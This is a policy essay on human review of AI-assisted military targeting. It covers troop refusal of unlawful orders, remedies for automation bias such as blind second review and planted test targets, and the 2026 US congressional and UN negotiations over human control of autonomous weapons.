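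In April 2025, about 950 current and former members of the air force reserve published a letter against continuing the war in Gaza. They warned that continuing it would kill hostages, soldiers and innocent civilians. Only about 10% of them were active reservists, and a signatory said the letter was "not a call to refusal", according to Zitun and Ganot, in *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed*.

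The military announced that active reservists who had signed could no longer serve. An army official told the Associated Press that nobody should "exploit their military status" while taking part in the fighting, quoted in Naharnet's *Israel's army says it will fire air force reservists*. The New Arab's *Israel fires 15 air force officers* later reported that 15 officers who had called for an end to the war had lost their posts without a hearing. The air force suspended another 17 signatories and let some return after they withdrew their names.

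These reservists lost their posts over a public letter, though they had not refused to do anything. An operator who sees this happen to colleagues may expect worse for holding up a strike. However, a public letter is very different from a doubt about one building, and an army can reasonably object when serving members use their position to campaign against a war.

Authority makes refusal much easier. During the Gaza war, the head of Israel's air force, Major General Tomer Bar, personally approved air strikes and blocked several that the army's Southern Command had requested. He cited "unprofessional conduct" in many of the requests. Ynet's *IDF generals clash over Gaza strike policy* describes a meeting at which the head of Southern Command demanded that he stop, and the two ended up shouting. A reviewer several ranks lower with the same doubts would have struggled to win that argument.

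### What troops say they would do

In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops about unlawful orders. Nine percent said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that the remaining 80% understand their duty to disobey.

When asked to describe unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter of the troops wrote about orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Just over 40% gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned unprompted.

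US troops' answers changed when researchers asked about particular orders. Of the troops asked first about dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first answered questions about the duty to disobey, according to The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). If about half the sample received each version of the survey, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law also raised their willingness to disobey an order to do so by 8 percentage points.

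A few questions about the law made a clear difference, at least to what troops said minutes later. More than half of the better-prepared group still said they would have bombed the city. Between a third and a half of all the troops said they would refuse orders to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop the bomb.

It is hard to predict from respondents' answers what they would do in an engagement. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls that "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Respondents risked no punishment and had no commander waiting for an answer, so they may have overstated their willingness to refuse.

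The troops also did not have to work out whether the targets were civilian, because the questions described the target as a civilian city or the people to be shot as civilians. A soldier who would certainly refuse to bomb a school could have approved the strike in Minab without hesitation if they did not know it would hit a school.

### Refusals that leave no record

Some troops in the survey said they would confront their superiors. Others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, leaving without permission or "becoming violently ill". These methods may be common, but a commander would record them as delays, absences or illness, so nobody could count them as refusals.

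Rumours of quiet refusal in Israel are equally hard to check. According to Democracy Now!, The Observer reported in 2006 that at least two Israeli pilots had deliberately missed targets in Lebanon because they feared they were bombing civilians. In 2025, many reservists reportedly failed to turn up for duty, but DW notes that the exact number is unknown and that their reasons varied.

The cases that reach the public are therefore a biased sample. Arkhipov's became known because the weapon was nuclear and a fellow officer eventually talked, after the brigade's commanders had tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Hering's became known because he appealed. The public will probably never hear of an image analyst who asks for one more look and saves a family. An operator who holds fire on a real enemy who later kills someone will probably stay unknown too, unless an inquiry links the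 death to that decision. Famous cases may make refusal look rarer, more harmful to the person who refuses, and more often correct than it is.

Refusing in secret protects the person who refuses, but can make the refusal less effective. The Conversation summarises two findings from the criminologist Eva Whitehead's study of cases in which troops disobeyed illegal orders. When some troops disobey, even indirectly, others find it easier to do the same, and those who refuse are most effective when they do so openly. A pilot who secretly drops a bomb wide may save the people in a house that day, but the next crew will not know that anyone had doubts about the strike.

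## Measures that make review and refusal workable

Most proposed remedies either help the operator notice a wrong target or make it easier to act on a doubt. The US Navy and Army have tried a few in simulators or on real weapons. For the others, the best evidence comes from people such as radiologists and airport screeners, who also look for rare problems among many routine cases.

### Showing the age and source of the data

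The simplest measure is to label each target with the date someone last confirmed what it is, who confirmed it and what evidence they used. Two reports based on the same database entry would count as one source. For the school in Minab, the label might have read "last confirmed seven years ago, one source".

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, a US Navy research programme on decisions under stress built a display that plotted a track's height and speed over time and listed the evidence for and against its being hostile. In small simulator trials in the 1990s, officers who used the display spotted more of the critical tracks early and spent less time asking each other what was going on. The display combined several features, so we cannot tell from the trials which one helped.

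Pilots also benefit from knowing how far to trust a system at a given moment. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a simulated aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence rise and fall stalled less often and reversed wrong responses more often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

A label is easy to display, but somebody has to enter the dates and sources, which is hard in a 1980s database that relies on manual input. Operators may also stop reading the labels. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts about drug safety. If half the files on a target list are old, half will carry a warning, and staff in a hurry will learn to click past it. US commanders reportedly bypassed warnings of this kind before the Minab strike.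 A stricter system would lock an old file until someone rechecks it or a named officer records a reason for going ahead.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Another remedy is to have the operator examine the evidence and record an answer before seeing the software's. If the two answers differ, someone checks the evidence again. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) argues for independent judgement in nuclear safety reviews. It warns that routinely seeing the AI's output first gradually changes how people review, and that reviewers find this change hard to notice.

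When software answers first, its errors can mislead even experienced reviewers. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms while showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

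Changing the order helps less than these numbers might suggest. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have become attached to their first answer.

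The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, which may partly explain their low rate of following wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order mattered.

This remedy takes too long for a Patriot crew with ten seconds. It also works badly when software has drawn up the list, because a building's presence on the list shows how the software classified it. Staff could get around this by mixing in buildings that the software did not choose, but they would then have to review more files.

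### A second reviewer who has not seen the first result

A second opinion is worth much less if the person giving it already knows the first opinion. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two colleagues who knew of the match confirmed it, and so did an expert appointed by the court. The FBI jailed Mayfield for two weeks before Spanish police traced the print to someone else.

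Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) then showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said they were the mistaken prints from the Mayfield case. Four of the five contradicted their earlier judgment and no longer called the prints a match. The sample was tiny, but the examiners were experienced.

A blind second review doubles the labour and, if either reviewer can block a strike, leads the force to reject more of the valid targets. For example, if 90 of 100 recommended targets are valid and each reviewer independently rejects 10% of those by mistake, the force loses about 17 valid targets with two reviewers, compared with 9 with one. It can recover some of them by sending disagreements to a third person.

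The second reviewer needs to work from different evidence, such as new imagery, and without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Hiding that answer does not help if both reviewers open the same outdated file. Staff reviewed the site in Minab several times over the years without correcting its entry.

### Planting known false targets

Airport scanners sometimes add an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. A headquarters could test reviewers the same way by adding to their queue a file that looks valid but contains a known error.

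People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Laboratory work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggests how planting extra targets in people's work might help. Short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, kept people's performance up when targets later became rare.

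*Operator Training and AI Literacy Records*, an anonymous guide for companies that must comply with EU rules on AI, recommends inserting test cases at random during normal work. If an operator agrees with the system when it is wrong, the guide treats this as automation bias. A single mistake is weak evidence, since the case may have been hard, but a pattern over many cases is informative.

Fake data planted to test reviewers is dangerous in a military setting because someone may act on it. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of NORAD, the US and Canadian air-defence command, and the computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off before officers established that radars had detected no missiles. A planted file on a headquarters review screen is safer, as long as the software withdraws it as soon as the reviewer decides and no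 weapon can receive it. Air-defence crews should see fake tracks only in a simulator, because a crew that suspects a live track may be a test could hesitate over a real missile.

### A minimum number of reviewers per target

A staffing rule ties the number of candidate targets to the number of reviewers available. If every candidate needs three half-hour reviews, 60 reviewers on eight-hour shifts can handle 320 candidates a day. A commander who wants to process 500 must find 34 more reviewers or take more than a day.

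The closest military evidence, the Tomahawk simulation described earlier, shows that a limit exists for one task, but not where it lies for target review. Hospitals provide a larger body of evidence. In a 2002 study of Pennsylvania hospitals, Linda Aiken and colleagues found that each additional surgical patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days. The study was observational, so better-staffed hospitals may also have been better in other ways. California has required minimum nurse-to-patient ratios since 2004.

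Trained analysts are scarce, so a force that respects the limit may strike fewer targets. Staff could also comply by leaving a file open for half an hour while doing something else. A sensible rule would need an exception for urgent targets, such as a missile launcher about to fire, and a record of how often commanders use that exception.

### An abort control

Patriot's Weapon Safe control blocks a launch until someone consents. Some other weapons can be redirected after launch. An operator can steer a laser-guided missile towards empty ground until the last seconds of flight, and newer Tomahawks can receive a different target over a satellite link.

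Such a link helps only if someone is watching the target and has the authority to use it. It also gives an enemy something to jam. An extra consent step before launch takes seconds that an air-defence crew may not have.

Airline pilots have a good way to abort a landing but rarely use it. A pilot whose approach is too fast or too high is supposed to break off the landing and go around, but research for the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews did so in only about 3% of such approaches. Most of the other 97% landed safely, which probably taught the pilots that going around was unnecessary. Operators who never find out that a doubtful strike was a mistake may likewise learn that aborting is unnecessary.

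### Protecting people who hold fire

Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for going around, but the 3% figure shows that such a promise has little effect by itself. Aviation has had more success getting people to report problems. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. The system has collected well over a million reports.

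The Military Whistleblower Protection Act already forbids reprisals against US service members for reporting a suspected violation of the law, but it does not cover a refusal to carry out a strike.

A force could add a narrower protection for operators who pause an engagement, record a reason and ask for one recheck. In the earlier model, removing the penalty for refusing lowered the level of doubt at which refusal was worthwhile from 42% to 17%. The risk is that some operators will pause during a real attack and people will die. Limiting the protection to a single recheck of a planned target would reduce that risk and prevent operators from using the protection to obstruct a war they oppose.

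| Remedy | Best-known military test | Best-known test elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Age and source of data | Navy simulator trials of a related display | Pilots in a simulator; drug alerts in hospitals |
| Operator's judgement first | Cadet experiment, without a comparison group | Veterinary radiology |
| Blind second reviewer | None widely known | Fingerprint examination |
| Planted false targets | None widely known | Airport screening; mammography |
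| Minimum staffing | Tomahawk simulation, on workload only | Nursing |
| Abort control | Patriot's Weapon Safe, in service | Airline go-arounds |
| Protection for holding fire | None widely known | Airline go-arounds; aviation incident reports |

Training supports all of these measures, but an army can easily buy equipment and neglect to train people to use it, as the slow progress in retraining Patriot crews shows. In their 2024 work on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues also recommend qualification standards for operators and consistent interfaces, so that people do not rely on habits from the previous version after an upgrade.

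### How to measure a human check

The number of overrides is very weak evidence that people are really deciding, though a commander might cite it as proof. Suppose four reviewers each see the same 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | Right recommendations rejected (of 90) | Override rate | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
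| A | 9 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 |
| C | 9 | 31 | 40% | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but A approves one wrong target and B approves nine. B rejects 10% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, which is no better than rejecting recommendations at random. C catches as many errors as A but also rejects a third of the valid targets, and commanders would soon try to bypass such a reviewer.

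Assessing a reviewer therefore requires two rates. The first is the share of wrong recommendations they reject, which is 90% for A and 10% for B. The second is the share of right recommendations they reject, which is about 1% for A and 34% for C. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, however many they reject.

To calculate these rates, a force has to know which recommendations were wrong. It already knows this for planted files. For the rest, a separate team with more time could re-examine a random sample. The sample has to include rejected files as well as approved ones, because a force that investigates only its strikes will not learn how many valid targets its reviewers rejected.

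The test also needs enough planted wrong recommendations to give a reliable result. If a reviewer catches 5 of 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. If one file in 20 is planted, reaching 100 planted files takes 2,000 reviews. One person doing 16 half-hour reviews a day would need half a year, but a team of 20 could do it in about a week. Measuring teams is therefore more practical than grading individuals, and it gives people less reason to fear the test.

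Planted errors should resemble real ones. Reviewers who reject a strike on a hospital with a red cross on its roof may still approve one on a school listed as a barracks in an old file. Some planted errors should be problems that the software fails to flag, to test for errors of omission. Results from a quiet month may not hold on the first day of a war, so the force has to keep measuring when the review queue is long.

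### Bills and hearings in Washington

In July 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defence systems would be exempt.

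The word "or" weakens the first requirement because, if oversight is enough, a supervisor with a veto might satisfy it without anyone having to approve each shot. The verification rule is more demanding, but a source can be free of AI without being recent or independent. In Minab, a commander could have checked Maven's recommendation against the official target database, which involved no AI and was wrong. A rule requiring a recent source, separate from the one the software used, would have been more likely to expose the error.

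Axios considers the annual defence policy bill the most likely place for any such measure. Congress has so far used these bills mostly to obtain information. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. The 2026 proposals to write parts of the Directive into law would go further, because a defence secretary could no longer remove those parts by signing a new version. But Congress would also enact the Directive's undefined standard of human judgement, and the law might still not cover software that recommends targets.

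At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress would do well to ask for the two rejection rates, because if the Pentagon has never measured them, it does not know how well its human check works.

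### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's expert group, proposes that states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Under the draft, states should also provide understandable interfaces, train operators in a weapon's limitations, make sure that people can deactivate it in time and limit how many engagements it can carry out by itself.

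A delegation was still defending the provisions on automation bias in the group's final session, according to a United Nations transcript. The provisions set a goal for states but specified no method or test. The European Union's AI Act, which excludes military systems, has a similar provision. Suppliers must enable the people who oversee high-risk AI to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that awareness is a weak remedy because the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

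The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, compared the report with the June draft and found many safeguards missing. States had removed a requirement that they be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what a weapon does. They had also removed the limit on the number of engagements and a rule against changing a weapon's targets or mission without human approval. The last deletion matters a great deal to operators because their approval means little if the weapon can later change what they approved.

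The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources, who described heavy editing in the last 15 hours of the talks. The public record shows that other states objected too. Hankyoreh 21 reports that India and Israel joined Russia in calling terms such as "traceability" unclear. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that.

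Delegates also argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained the year before that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. If "human" applies only to judgement, a machine could arguably exercise the control. The report uses "control and human judgement". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that even this wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

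The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition is broad in one respect, because sensors and software in a network might count as parts of a weapon merely because they can contribute to an attack. But software that only passes a list of targets to people, as Lavender did, seems to fall outside it. A 20-second check by a person may therefore be enough to exempt a targeting system from the future rules.

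In November, the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts the last night, partly from what delegates said in the hallways. At about two in the morning on 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions under the text. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

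The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as more talks without a firm commitment. Both descriptions are fair, but any single state can still block a binding text in 2028.

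### Whether binding rules would cost lives

Opponents of binding rules can argue that delay from a slow check also leads to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes strikes on 100 missile launchers, and that 10 of the proposals are wrong and would each kill eight civilians. A mandatory check catches half of the errors, saving 40 people, but takes 20 minutes. During that time, five real launchers fire and kill ten people each, so ten more people die than would have died without the check.

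An operator who must approve every shot would also have too little time during a mass drone attack. The House bill exempts missile defence, but a lawyer would have to work out whether the exemption covers drones. Jamming is another problem, because a weapon that needs a person's approval near the target is useless once the enemy cuts the link. For both reasons, an army that requires this approval may lose to one that does not.

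Israel made a legal version of the argument in Geneva. It said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess harm from the information available, and that an attack is not unlawful just because nobody could foresee the weapon's effects. A stricter rule would hold machines to a standard that soldiers have never met.

Supporters reply that the cases where delay does the most harm are the easiest to exempt, and that the American bill already exempts the main one. Waiting a day to check a building does not let a launcher escape. Even the launcher example favors the check if reviewers catch nine of the ten errors instead of five, because the check then saves 72 lives and leads to the loss of 50. Opponents can answer that supporters have not shown that reviewers would catch nine in ten errors in a real war, and the public evidence does not settle whether they would.

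### Whether to ban some uses instead

Others think human approval cannot be made to work for some weapons. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that simply adding a person to an automated decision does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect blame. Operators check a system less the better it works, so engineers can't solve the problem by making it more accurate. A poor check may also leave an army worse off than no check, because commanders believe someone is reviewing the system's decisions.

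The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can surrender or be wounded in a moment, after which attacking him is illegal, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could be used without risking a breach of the law. The paper would also limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These are unlikely to become civilian between approval and attack, whereas a bus that carried soldiers may return to civilian use within a day.

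Human Rights Watch (2026) took a less absolute position on the draft itself. In September, it urged states to adopt the draft in its current form or a stronger one, and singled out the paragraph on the human role as one to keep.

Those who oppose a ban can reply that it would not cover the most troubling recent cases. People approved the strike on the school in Minab and the names on Lavender's list, so neither involved an autonomous weapon as the UN text uses the term. People also make terrible mistakes without software, as they did in Belgrade and Kunduz. If a weapon that recognises tanks makes mistakes less often than a tired gunner, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths.

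Supporters of a ban could extend it to particular uses of targeting software, such as marking individuals for death based on a score. Such a rule would cover Lavender, but it would be hard to enforce because an army can always say that an officer also looked at other evidence. Inspectors could test that claim only with records of what the officer opened, for how long, and how many names the officer rejected.
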